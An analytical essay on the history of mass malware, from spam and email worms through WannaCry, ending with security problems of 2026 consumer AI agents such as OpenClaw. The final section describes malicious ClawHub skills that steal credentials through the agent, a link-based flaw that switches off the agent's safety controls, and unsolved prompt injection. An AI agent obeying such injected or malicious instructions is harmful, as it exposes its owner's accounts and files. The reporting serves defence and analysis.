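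The FTC considered authentication the most promising tool against anonymous spammers, and Bill Gates promised in January 2004 that spam would be solved within two years. USENIX's columnist pointed out that SPF, an authentication scheme, caused trouble for people who forwarded mail between addresses, tied users closely to their email providers, and did nothing about hijacked PCs. The columnist also expected large providers to adopt it much more readily than small ones. Spammers could get around authentication by registering a new domain and authenticating that. Authentication could expose worms that forged the sender, such as Sobig.F, but it would not have stopped Melissa, which sent its messages from the victim's own account. It was most useful for filtering, because a sender's good reputation was a reliable signal only if nobody else could use the sender's name.

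### Quarantining infected customers

Quarantine means restricting an infected customer's connection until someone cleans the computer. In June 2004 six large email companies proposed disconnecting consumers whose infected computers sent spam in bulk, according to a news report relayed in NANOG's *Unplugging spamming PCs*. Unlike port blocking, quarantine could reduce the number of infections. But the provider had to pay to find the customer, explain the problem and often help fix it, while most of the benefit went to people who weren't its customers.

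Internet providers seem to have contacted few of their customers with infected machines. Van Eeten and colleagues describe one provider with more than four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month. Researchers usually estimate that around 5 percent of all machines are infected, which would be 200,000 for this provider. Even at 1 percent there would be 40,000, and contacting all their owners at that pace would take more than three years, without counting new infections.

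By 2010 governments were encouraging providers to do more. Internet providers with over 90 percent of the Dutch market had signed an agreement to act against botnets, the German government was paying for a call centre to help owners clean their computers, and Australia's largest providers were preparing a voluntary code. Van Eeten and colleagues found no data on how many customers the Dutch companies contacted or quarantined.

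### Fifty companies with half the infected machines

In a study funded by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Van Eeten and colleagues asked whether providers were the right place to act. They used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had published or used, so all the email it received was spam. Between 2005 and 2008, 138 million internet addresses connected to it. The researchers treated each address as a sign of an infected machine, because botnets sent 80 to 90 percent of spam, and matched the addresses to 200 providers in 40 countries.

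Those 200 providers accounted for 63 to 69 percent of the addresses worldwide. The top ten had about 30 percent and the top 50 more than half, while the other 150 added only 8 percentage points. Estimates of the number of internet providers worldwide ranged from 4,000 to 100,000. A government hoping to reduce botnets could therefore focus on the providers that mattered most, which were well known and easy to reach, rather than try to persuade thousands of small companies, some of them run for criminals.

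The researchers also found that, among providers with similar numbers of customers, the worst typically had about 100 times as many infected addresses as the best. Even within the United States or Germany, where providers faced the same laws, the gap was at least tenfold. The worst performers changed little, and 34 providers were among the 50 largest sources in all four years. Large providers did slightly better per customer than small ones, although they were commonly believed to be careless because they were too big to block.

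Van Eeten and colleagues concluded from these differences that providers could do better under existing conditions. The evidence is weaker on how much the providers' own efforts explain the differences. Providers that blocked port 25 could appear less infected than they were. One computer could also appear under many addresses, though the pattern held when the researchers used daily counts or the volume of spam instead. Providers also had different customers, and countries with more pirated software generally had more infections.

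Although providers could act, researchers disagreed about who should pay. In 2008, Ross Anderson and colleagues proposed making providers liable for infected machines, with fixed damages if they were slow to respond to requests to remove them. Van Eeten and colleagues replied that providers did not cause the problem and would bear substantial costs in solving it. Customers also could not tell which provider was more secure, so providers could not expect to win customers by spending more on security.

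### CAN-SPAM and the opt-in rule

The US CAN-SPAM Act took effect on 1 January 2004. It allowed businesses to send unsolicited advertising email, but they had to stop when a recipient objected. Each message needed accurate information about its origin, an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. The Act also created five federal crimes, including sending bulk advertising through somebody else's computer without permission. Pinsent Masons gives the maximum penalties as $6 million in fines and five years in prison. Government agencies and internet providers could sue, but recipients could not.

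The European Union had chosen the opposite rule in its 2002 directive on electronic privacy. A business needed a person's consent before sending advertising email, except to existing customers about similar products. Member states had to put this into national law by the end of October 2003. The rule's effect on spam is hard to isolate, since much of Europe's spam came from senders elsewhere. A criminal who sent spam through hijacked PCs under false names broke both the American and the European rule, so the choice between them mattered most for companies that meant to obey the law.

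The FTC reported to Congress in December 2005 that CAN-SPAM was effective. Among 100 leading online shops, all offered a way to opt out and 89 percent honored opt-out requests. Government agencies and providers had brought more than 50 cases under the Act. Its definition of a sender included anyone who paid others to send the messages, so advertisers could not avoid liability by hiring a spammer. Congress wrote in the Act that legislation could not solve the problem without technology and international cooperation.

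This is a good defence of the Act as a code for honest businesses and a basis for lawsuits. The FTC's claim that spam was declining is less convincing, as Mark (2005) noted when he reported the agency's admission that better filtering might have contributed more than the law. AOL's customers received 75 percent less spam in 2004 than in 2003, but that figure counts only spam that got past AOL's filters. Spam also made up 67 percent of the mail handled by the filtering company MX Logic in the first eight months of 2005, down 9 percent from the same period of 2004. But MessageLabs' figures, which the FTC also cited, put the share at 63 percent when Congress passed the Act and 65 percent in July 2005.

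Others saw no improvement. The email expert John Levine wrote in *FTC says CAN SPAM is working. Are they kidding?* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2005) that he had noticed no drop in spam at his own mail server. In *The Web* (2005), a United Press International column, the lawyer Edward Naughton called the Act "largely ineffective", and another lawyer suggested letting citizens sue. CAN-SPAM also overrode most state spam laws, including a stricter California law that would have required consent. An analyst quoted in ADTmag's *Spinning CANSPAM* (2006) thought some state laws had made spammers hesitate but the federal law had not.

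In practice, the penalties were small. In one case the court ordered the defendants to pay $230,000 but suspended all but $20,000 because they could not afford the full amount. The FTC also had no power to force foreign companies to reveal who was behind a website, and American law often stopped it from sharing its own evidence with foreign agencies.

CAN-SPAM did not apply to messages that only carried a worm, because they advertised nothing. It also did not cover phishing, in which criminals pose as a bank or shop to get passwords and card numbers. An industry group counted 176 phishing attacks in January 2004 and 14,135 in July 2005. The FTC argued that existing fraud laws covered phishing.

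### Worm authors in court

Individuals wrote most of the worms of these years, so police could hope to find them. Four cases ended as follows:

| Worm | Suspect | Arrest or charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa, March 1999 | David L. Smith, United States | April 1999 | 20 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, May 2002 |
| ILOVEYOU, May 2000 | Onel de Guzman, Philippines | June 2000 | Prosecutors dropped the charges, August 2000 |
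| Variant of Blaster, August 2003 | Jeffrey Lee Parson, United States | August 2003 | 18 months in prison, January 2005 |
| Sasser, May 2004 | Sven Jaschan, Germany | May 2004 | 21 months, suspended, July 2005 |

The Philippines had no law against writing or releasing a worm in May 2000. Prosecutors tried to use a law on credit card fraud, but it did not fit what de Guzman had done. The country passed a law against hacking and viruses in June, but could not apply it retroactively. In 2020 he admitted to a journalist that he had written the worm.

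The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in November 2001, aimed to close such gaps. Member countries had to make it a crime to break into computers, damage data or disrupt systems, and had to help each other preserve evidence and extradite suspects. It took effect in 2004, and the Philippines joined in 2018.

Van Eeten and colleagues tested whether signing the Convention went with fewer infections. Providers in signatory countries had 0.13 fewer spam-sending addresses per subscriber. The average across all providers was 0.19, so signatories had a little under 50 percent fewer than the others. But the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the number of subscribers, education and software piracy. The result for the London Action Plan, a network of spam enforcement agencies that began in 2004, was a little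 stronger. The paper reports that its members had 12 percent fewer, apparently because the researchers read a difference of 0.12 addresses per subscriber as a percentage. The table's figures imply about 46 percent. The direction of this effect also changed with the statistical model, and countries that joined may already have taken security more seriously.

Microsoft set up a $5 million reward fund in November 2003. It offered $250,000 each for information about who wrote Blaster and Sobig, and later the same amount for the second version of Mydoom. Nobody collected those rewards. The fund did help catch the writer of Sasser, Sven Jaschan, an 18-year-old student who had also written Netsky. People who knew him approached Microsoft, and German police arrested him about a week after the worm appeared. Two informants shared $250,000 after his conviction.

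In September 2004 the FTC considered a similar reward for information about spammers. Its more than 60 spam cases suggested three obstacles: finding the spammer, proving responsibility and recovering money. The FTC thought a reward might help if it produced evidence on those points. A teenager who boasted to his friends was easier to inform on than a secretive criminal business.

The sequence of events shows no clear deterrent effect. Police arrested Smith within a week of Melissa, but ILOVEYOU followed a year later, and Code Red and Nimda appeared before he was sentenced. Parson had only modified someone else's worm, and police never publicly identified who wrote the original Blaster, Code Red or Slammer. More people might have released worms without the arrests, but these cases cannot show how many. Arrests also did not stop copies already in circulation, and Netsky kept infecting computers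 after its author confessed.

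## 2005–2017: Mass worms become rare, and other attacks replace them

After Sasser in May 2004, more than four years passed before another network worm infected millions of computers. The most complete list of large worms comes from a dataset of costly attacks that Johansmeyer (2024) compiled in *Perception Shapes Reality* for the study of cyber insurance. Halstead and Righetti found that 17 of its 21 attacks were worms, and added data on how each one spread and how many machines it infected. The losses below, in 2025 dollars, are the figures Johansmeyer (2026) chose for an updated list in *Rewriting History*.

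| Worm | Year | Main route | Machines infected | Loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1999 | Email | 100,000 | 2.9 |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Email | 50 million | 32.3 |
| Klez | 2001 | Email | 7 million | 39.6 |
| Code Red | 2001 | Network | 360,000 | 4.7 |
| Nimda | 2001 | Both | over 1.3 million | 3.1 |
| SirCam | 2001 | Email | 2.3 million | 2.1 |
| Sobig | 2003 | Email | over 1 million | 73.0 |
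| Slammer | 2003 | Network | over 75,000 | 2.0 |
| Swen | 2003 | Email | 1.5 million | 18.1 |
| Mimail | 2003 | Email | 21,000 | 17.5 |
| Yaha | 2003 | Email | unknown | 21.7 |
| Mydoom | 2004 | Email | 500,000 | 72.8 |
| Sasser | 2004 | Network | 500,000 to 1 million | 1.0 |
| Storm | 2007 | Email | 1 to 50 million | 17.5 |
| Conficker | 2008 | Network | 10 million | 15.9 |
| WannaCry | 2017 | Network | 230,000 | 5.2 |
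| NotPetya | 2017 | Network | 670,000 | 13.0 |

Thirteen of the 17 worms date from 1999 to 2004, about two a year. Four date from the next 19 years, about one every five years. The only two after 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, and both used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

An attack qualified for the list if it hit a "significant" number of victims and a public source put the damage above $800 million. Johansmeyer chose that threshold because $1 billion would have excluded two events. The rule leaves out any worm without a large enough published damage estimate, however much harm it did. Blaster is missing, although it infected more computers than some of the worms listed. Adding it would make the early years look even worse, so its absence does not undermine the trend.

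### What the worms cost

Healey (2026) writes in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that worms caused losses of more than $250 billion between 1999 and 2004. That total comes from Johansmeyer, whose updated figures for the 13 early worms add up to $291 billion. Healey led an investment bank's response to several of the worms, and the bank disconnected from the internet for a week because of Slammer.

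Johansmeyer collected 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles about the worst viruses in history. Few of the sources explained their methods, and some probably copied each other. When the estimates disagreed, he used his own judgment. For Nimda he had estimates of $635 million and $1.5 billion, and used the higher one. For Melissa he chose $1.3 billion and discarded the FBI's $80 million as an outlier, although Melissa's author had accepted a figure of more than $80 million in his plea agreement.

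Johansmeyer used the security firm mi2g's figures for Sobig, Mydoom, Klez and Swen, which make up 70 percent of the $291 billion. The firm never published its model, and critics accused it of inflating the numbers to attract customers. Johansmeyer considers mi2g credible and even counts other experts' criticism in its favour. Halstead and Righetti disagree, pointing out that mi2g's figures imply a 46-fold rise in damage between 1999 and 2003, while an annual survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI found a 1.6-fold rise. At the survey's rate, losses would have grown from their 1999 level to about $4 billion in 2003, not the $120 billion that mi2g's figures imply.

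The loss per infected machine is another reason for doubt. Mimail's loss was $8.9 billion in 2003 dollars, or more than $420,000 for each of its 21,000 machines. The journalist St Sauver mentions paid $800 to have a computer cleaned. Either the loss or the number of machines must be badly wrong.

Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were ten or more times too high, and they present Johansmeyer as sceptical too. He does call his sources questionable, but his doubts are milder than theirs. He argues that cyberattacks cost less than people fear, since 27 years of them cost only slightly more than the natural disasters of 2024 alone, and smaller true losses would strengthen his argument. Healey cites the same total to show how bad the worm years were, so inflated estimates weaken that case.

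### Whether the decline is real

Halstead and Righetti think the downward trend is real because they found no reason to think the exaggeration changed over time. But their own comparison suggests that it did. If the survey is right about growth, mi2g's exaggeration increased almost 30-fold between 1999 and 2003. Later attacks might then be missing from the list only because nobody was publishing such large numbers any more.

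A harsher test cuts the early losses and leaves the later ones unchanged. If the true losses from the 13 early worms were a tenth of those listed, seven worms would still pass the $800 million threshold. If they were a thirtieth, which would reduce the total from $291 billion to about $10 billion, four would still pass: Sobig, Mydoom, Klez and ILOVEYOU. Four in six years is about three times the rate of the following 19 years, so the rate still declines.

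The infection counts also point to a decline, but they are not much more reliable. The count of 50 million for ILOVEYOU is 100 times the number of affected systems that CERT/CC recorded in the worm's first days.

### Whether worms became harder to write

Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, collected the source code of 456 malicious programs from 1975 to 2016 and estimated the work behind each one from its length. They used a standard formula based on data from many ordinary software projects:

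person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

A program of 10,000 lines would therefore take about 27 person-months. The same method gives two weeks for ILOVEYOU, two months for Sasser and eight months for Mydoom. By comparison, Halstead and Righetti's own estimate for WannaCry and NotPetya is at least a year of work by people with the skills of a state agency.

The growth rate is uncertain. Calleja and colleagues describe effort as growing nearly tenfold per decade, but the rate they fitted, 11 percent a year, gives less than threefold. They also warn that their trends matter more than the absolute values. Only 58 of the programs were worms, and the largest programs were mostly botnets and tools for controlling other people's computers, which needed web interfaces and databases. The formula also counts copied code as if it had been written from scratch. For example, Mydoom and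 a later bot called HellBot shared 2,546 lines, including the code for relaying email.

*MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with 6,032 malicious Windows programs, mostly from 2014 to 2025. The average program had 5,721 lines of code, down from 6,567 in the earlier collection, and took an estimated 17.5 person-months to develop, down from 19.4. Malicious programs did not simply keep getting bigger. But all of these samples came from the code-sharing site GitHub, where professional criminals are unlikely to publish their best work.

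Program length is a poor measure of how hard it is to make a worm spread. Slammer was tiny, yet it spread much faster than Code Red or Blaster. Its author needed a flaw that many reachable computers still had, and such flaws became harder to find as defences improved.

### What could have stopped them

No single defence could have stopped all the worms, because they spread in different ways. Nine of the 13 early worms travelled mainly by email, and patches and firewalls did little to stop those. Email filters better explain their decline. Microsoft introduced its SmartScreen filter in 2003 and reported the next year that it caught more than 90 percent of unwanted mail.

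A filter can end an epidemic without catching every copy of a worm. Suppose each infected computer sends 1,000 copies and three recipients open the attachment, infecting their own computers. The worm spreads. If filters remove 90 percent of the copies, each infection leads to an average of 0.3 more, and the worm dies out. In practice, the effect depended on how quickly the filters could recognise a new worm.

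Network worms faced firewalls and faster patching. Microsoft counted how many systems installed the relevant update in its first week:

| Worm | Updated in first week | First known exploit, relative to patch |
|---|---|---|
| Blaster, 2003 | 36 million | 11 days after |
| Sasser, 2004 | 95 million | 4 days after |
| Zotob, 2005 | 127 million | 2 days after |
| Conficker.B, 2008 | 409 million | 11 days before |

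Patches reached 11 times as many systems in a week in 2008 as in 2003, partly because there were more computers and partly because of automatic updates. But attackers also became faster, so patching alone would not have been enough. Home routers also helped people who knew nothing about patches. A router that shares one internet address among several computers normally drops a connection that none of them requested, because it has no record of which computer should receive it. Microsoft's firewall and home routers both spread after 2003, while internet providers were blocking the same ports, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which mattered most.

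Criminals also had less reason to write worms. Healey dates the "rise of the professionals" to the mid-2000s, when criminals and spies began to make more use of intrusions that depended on staying hidden. Halstead and Righetti add that a worm is hard to control, so it may bring international pressure on the criminals or infect computers in the country that shelters them. These reasons apply to people who wanted money, but they don't explain why people who wanted attention also stopped. By Halstead and Righetti's count, only a quarter of the 17 worms were clearly released for money. Sasser's teenage author apparently wanted to prove his skill, and better defences more likely explain why nobody like him succeeded later.

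### Conficker, 2008

Conficker showed that criminals could still build a huge worm after these changes. Microsoft released an emergency patch on 23 October 2008, and the worm appeared in early November. Qualys' *Conficker Worm* (2009) reported that just over half of the machines it measured had the patch after about 30 days, and that patching then slowed. Qualys sold security scanning to businesses, so its figures are weak evidence about home computers.

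Later versions of Conficker could also spread without the flaw, by guessing weak passwords and by copying themselves to removable drives that Windows would run automatically when someone plugged them in. *Some conficker lessons learned* (de Beaupre, 2009) relays an account of a university outbreak in which most of the infected machines had the patch and up-to-date anti-virus software. Running drives automatically was another unsafe default, which the patch did not fix.

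The Conficker Working Group, a group of companies and researchers led by Microsoft, cut the Conficker worm's operators off from the infected machines. Nearly everyone interviewed for a review of the group's work considered this part of the work a success (Chapman, 2011, *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*). Dark Reading (2012) reported that the worm was on some 6.5 million machines when the group disabled the botnet and still on 1.7 million at the end of 2011, by then spreading mainly through weak or stolen passwords.

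Conficker's operators never used it for a major attack. According to Halstead and Righetti, its success had attracted so much attention that the Ukrainian group behind it considered it too risky to use.

### WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes how, on 12 May 2017, staff in Britain's National Health Service turned on their computers and found a red screen demanding $300 in bitcoin for their files. WannaCry had encrypted them. It spread without anyone having to open anything, through a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched in March. The Shadow Brokers had published the tool for exploiting the flaw in April, so anyone could attack machines whose owners had not installed the patch.

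WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines within hours. Before encrypting anything, it checked whether a website with a meaningless name existed. A security researcher found the name in the code and registered it about seven hours into the attack, after which most new infections did no damage.

NotPetya followed in June. Russia aimed it at Ukraine, and Microsoft traced it to Ukrainian tax software. It also reached international companies, including the shipping firm Maersk. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying would not have recovered victims' files.

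Losses from NotPetya and WannaCry are better documented than those from the early worms, though still uncertain. One study of NotPetya found $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion in lost revenue at firms that depended on them. It left out Ukraine, which had three quarters of the infections, but it may also have counted sales that moved to competitors. A calculation based on the Ukrainian finance minister's estimate gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti estimate about $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry.

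They also treat the leak as a natural experiment. After more than eight years without a huge worm, two appeared within months of powerful tools becoming public, which suggests that a lack of such tools had held attackers back. North Korea was behind WannaCry and Russia behind NotPetya. The evidence is weaker for hobbyists and criminals, who could download the same tools but released no comparable worm. Halstead and Righetti think that most hobbyists would have struggled with the remaining work of building one, and that criminal groups may have been unwilling to release one.

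### Where criminals made their money

WannaCry's bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000, or roughly a dollar per infected machine, partly because the attackers could not tell which victims had paid. North Korea stole far more, $81 million, from Bangladesh's central bank in a single targeted attack.

Other criminals had already moved to quieter methods, and phishing was growing fast by 2005. The Zeus program, from 2007, stole from bank accounts, and CryptoLocker, from 2013, was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Johansmeyer's updated list puts losses at $3 billion for Zeus and $665 million for CryptoLocker before inflation, though the same doubts about sources apply. Cryptocurrency made ransoms easier to collect, and ransomware gangs could choose victims able to pay. Attracting too much attention remained dangerous. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals,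 but it arrested members of the DarkSide gang after an attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident.

Johansmeyer's data leaves out most of this crime because he excluded attacks on single companies, such as the breach of the credit agency Equifax, which cost $1.4 billion. The data would omit a criminal who gave up worms to rob one bank at a time, or a gang that extorted hundreds of firms separately. It is therefore evidence that attacks on many victims at once became rare, but not that computer crime declined.

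Events with many victims became more frequent again after May 2023, though they were smaller. Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, counts four in 16 months, with total losses of $5.7 billion. One of the four was a faulty update, not an attack. The security company CrowdStrike sent it to customers in July 2024, and it crashed Windows computers around the world. Automatic updates had shortened the time that flaws stayed unpatched, but they also let one vendor's mistake reach millions of machines before anyone could stop it.

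## 2023–2026: Consumer AI agents reach millions of people

AI assistants began to act on other companies' services in 2023, when OpenAI added plug-ins to ChatGPT. A plug-in could look up flights or fill a shopping basket, but only at companies that had built one, and OpenAI retired plug-ins in 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicked and typed on ordinary websites from a browser on OpenAI's servers. At first only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it. In October OpenAI released Atlas, a browser for people's own computers, whose agent could work on sites where the user had signed in.

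AI agents reached many more people in 2026. The free program OpenClaw became popular in January, Meta launched Muse in September, and OpenAI opened Dots to ordinary subscribers in December.

### How many people use them

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, created OpenClaw. It began as Clawdbot, became Moltbot on 27 January after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and took its present name three days later. On 29 January, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that the project had gained more than 85,000 stars in about a week on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a one-click bookmark, so it measures interest more than use. People also sent their agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An academic quoted by Fortune (2026) put the number of agents there at 770,000,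 though one owner could create several.

Meta's numbers are firmer because Muse requires an account. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published on 8 September, described the agent as secure, private and built for everyone. Six weeks later, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is an average of about 230,000 a day. The research firm Sensor Tower had independently estimated a similar number of downloads.

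Far fewer people use Muse regularly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that about 25 percent of those who had set it up used it every day (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*), which would be roughly 2.5 million people. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when more than 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one instruction and more than 4 million used it in some way. About a million people a week were therefore using it without giving it any instructions, perhaps by reading what it had prepared unprompted.

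OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026, Forlini reported in Fortune. Customers on more expensive plans had been offered them since September, but most users can have had Dots for only a few days.

### What OpenClaw could reach

An owner installs OpenClaw on an old laptop, a small desktop computer or a rented server, connects it to a language model, and messages it through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Palo Alto Networks reported that OpenClaw could browse, shop, read and write files, manage a calendar and send email for its owner, among other tasks. It could also run any command on the computer, as an email attachment could in 1999.

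By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking. *Security*, the project's own documentation, describes this as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", meaning that the developers chose it for convenience. Owners who want a sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can touch, have to turn it on. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an unsigned check of the February code, reported instead that the agent's tools needed human confirmation by default, so either the setting changed between versions or the check was wrong.

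The security company Tenable also found that the agent stored its memories, its profile of the owner and its keys to other services as plain text. Anyone who got into the agent could therefore get into the owner's accounts.

Steinberger was open about the danger. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz of the security company Bitsight quotes him as saying, "Most non-techies should not install this." The installer also displayed a warning.

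### How owners put it on the internet

OpenClaw has a control page that the owner opens in a web browser. On a normal installation, the page accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys. But Techzine reports that the security company SecurityScorecard claimed OpenClaw automatically accepted connections from the public internet. The unsigned check of the code found that this was true only for installations in Docker, a system that packages a program with everything it needs to run. OpenClaw still ships its Docker packages with the page open to outside connections.

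The default for everyone else was therefore safer than that of Windows XP, which left its firewall off. Many owners changed it because they wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere. Cruz traced what typically happened next:

1. The owner rented a cheap server, as many online influencers recommended, and chose the setup option that accepts connections from other machines.
2. The control page then refused to work, because the connection was not encrypted and did not come from the same computer.
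3. Some owners got around the error by changing one setting that turned off the check of which device was connecting.
4. Others installed a reverse proxy, a program that receives visitors' requests and passes them on. OpenClaw trusted connections from its own machine, and now every visitor seemed to come from there, so a stranger might get in without a password.

Until the end of January, an owner could also set up the program without a password to get it working. In 2003, support staff talked customers through turning off the Windows firewall for the same reason.

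### Why the counts differ

Censys saw the number of exposed OpenClaw instances rise from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, up to 31 January. Within three weeks, security companies had published figures ranging from 88 to 312,000. Those two extremes came from Modat and from Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*. SecurityScorecard's scan, described in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, found more than 40,000, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gave the exact total. A few days later, Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that the total had more than tripled.

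| Counted by | Date, 2026 | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modat | 28 January | Reachable control pages among 1,487 instances that announced themselves on a network | 88 |
| Censys | 31 January | Pages titled with either of the program's first two names | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Different instances on the default port, added up over 13 days | over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | Matches by page icon, security certificate or domain name | 40,214 |
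| Constantinescu, from SecurityScorecard | 12 February | Instances facing the internet | over 135,000 |
| Flare | 18 February | Machines with the default port open | over 312,000 |

Censys took a snapshot and searched only for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed anyone who had already installed the renamed version. Cruz added up daily scans, so his total includes instances that their owners had shut down before the end. SecurityScorecard first searched by title and found 24,034 instances, close to Censys' figure, then widened its search and had more than 40,000 by the end. Techzine attributes the rise to growth during the investigation, but the wider search probably explains part of it. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses, so it may have counted some machines more than once. Flare's number is the least informative,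 since an open port does not prove that OpenClaw is behind it.

The gap between the counts grew in March. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, cites a count of more than 500,000 instances late that month. longform.social, a personal blog and a weak source, attributes a count of 63,070 on 31 March to Censys. The blog calls this a 53 percent fall from SecurityScorecard's 135,000, but the two companies used different methods. Censys' own figures went from 21,639 to 63,070 in two months, which suggests that exposure was still rising, although Censys may have changed its method in between.

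Even an accurate count would not show how many agents were unprotected, because most of the pages that Censys found still asked for a token, a code that works like a password. SecurityScorecard's estimates of how many were vulnerable are also inconsistent. Infosecurity Magazine reports the company's figure as 63 percent, but the company's own article gives 35.4 percent. The 12,812 instances that an attacker could supposedly take over are 32 percent of the total.

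The counts also don't describe home computers very well. Censys found at least 30 percent of the instances on servers of the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, and SecurityScorecard found 45 percent there. These scans usually miss an agent on a laptop behind a home router.

### What the January fixes changed

The main fixes came in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January (The Hacker News, *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link*, 2026). According to OpenClaw's *Changelog*, the developers removed the option to run without a password and made the program refuse connections by default unless the owner had set a password or token. They also made it treat requests from outside addresses that came through a proxy as coming from strangers, unless the owner had marked the proxy as trusted.

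The same version fixed a flaw that put even careful owners at risk. The control page accepted the address of the agent's server from a link, connected to that address as soon as the page loaded, and sent it the owner's stored token. An attacker could therefore get the token by persuading the owner to click a prepared link. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the malicious page could then connect to the agent on the owner's computer, switch off its safety controls and run commands. GitLab notes that this worked even on agents that accepted only local connections, because the owner's browser made the connection for the attacker. A firewall like the one in Windows XP would not have helped, because the connection started on the owner's computer.

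Version 2026.1.30 stopped attackers from using the agent's handling of media files to read other files on the computer. It also fixed a bug that could set the default token to the word "undefined".

Several weaknesses remained after the fixes. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a password, which a guessing program would find at once. Prompt injection was also still possible. OpenClaw's documentation describes it as unsolved and advises owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model.

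The patches protected only owners who installed them. In SecurityScorecard's February data, 39.5 percent of the exposed instances still had the name Clawdbot and 38.5 percent the name Moltbot. The version that fixed the one-click hole also renamed the program, so at least 78 percent probably lacked the fix about ten days after its release. Some of the other 22 percent were new installations, so fewer than 22 percent had updated. The website administrators Rescorla studied did slightly better in 2002, when 23 percent patched OpenSSL within a week. Cruz saw people continue to install Moltbot after its replacement came out, and could not explain why.

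### Malicious skills

OpenClaw's users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. In early February, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. A skill can do harm without exploiting a flaw in OpenClaw. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, points out that the skill's author can act through every account where the agent is signed in.

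The best-documented count of malicious skills on ClawHub comes from the security company Koi (2026). Its researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to examine all 2,857 skills then in the registry and checked the agent's findings himself. They identified 341 as malicious, or 12 percent, and 335 of those appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. By 16 February Koi had found 824 among more than 10,700 skills, a share of under 8 percent, because the registry had grown faster than the number of malicious skills found. Koi sells protection against such software, but it published the names of the 341 skills so that others could check.

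Most of the skills in the campaign relied on a trick that would have worked on a Windows user in 2000. The skill had a professional-looking description, with a section of "prerequisites" that told the owner to install another program first. On Windows this was an archive locked with a password, which kept anti-virus software from looking inside. On a Mac, the owner had to paste a command into the Terminal. The program that arrived was usually an information stealer. The Mac version, Atomic Stealer, rents for $500 to $1,000 a month and takes:

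- passwords from the Mac's password store and from browsers
- the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet
- Telegram chats and login sessions
- files from the desktop and documents folders

The disguises indicate which users the thieves were targeting. Koi counted 111 fake cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube tools and 28 programs that claimed to keep other software up to date. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's own software, to catch users who mistyped it. Six skills worked differently. Two searched a betting market as advertised, but each search also opened a hidden connection that gave the attacker control of the computer. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the attacker the file where the agent kept its keys.

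Other companies arrived at different totals. Unit 42 cites a finding by the anti-virus company Bitdefender that about 17 percent of the skills it analysed carried malicious code. VPNCentral reports that the Chinese security company Antiy counted 1,184 malicious skills from only 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* covers the same campaign that Koi discovered. The three companies examined different samples on different dates, and Antiy's total may include skills that ClawHub had already deleted. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) summarises a separate audit by the company Snyk, which found that 283 of 3,984 skills exposed keys or passwords to the language model. Those 283 skills were carelessly written rather than malicious and should be counted separately.

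Koi sent its list to ClawHub for removal. VPNCentral reported that many of the skills stayed available after the first deletions. In version 2026.2.6, OpenClaw's developers added a scanner for dangerous code in skills, and the project also announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. Starting with a test version dated 31 March, OpenClaw blocked add-ons that failed the scan unless the owner overrode it.

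### Agents that a company hosts

Muse and Dots run on their makers' servers, so their owners can't leave a control page exposed or forget to install a patch, the two problems that left most OpenClaw instances open. They also can't use an inbox, calendar or bank account until the owner connects it. The agent in Atlas, by contrast, works in a browser where the owner may already be signed in to many sites, so OpenAI recommended using it signed out whenever a task did not require an account.

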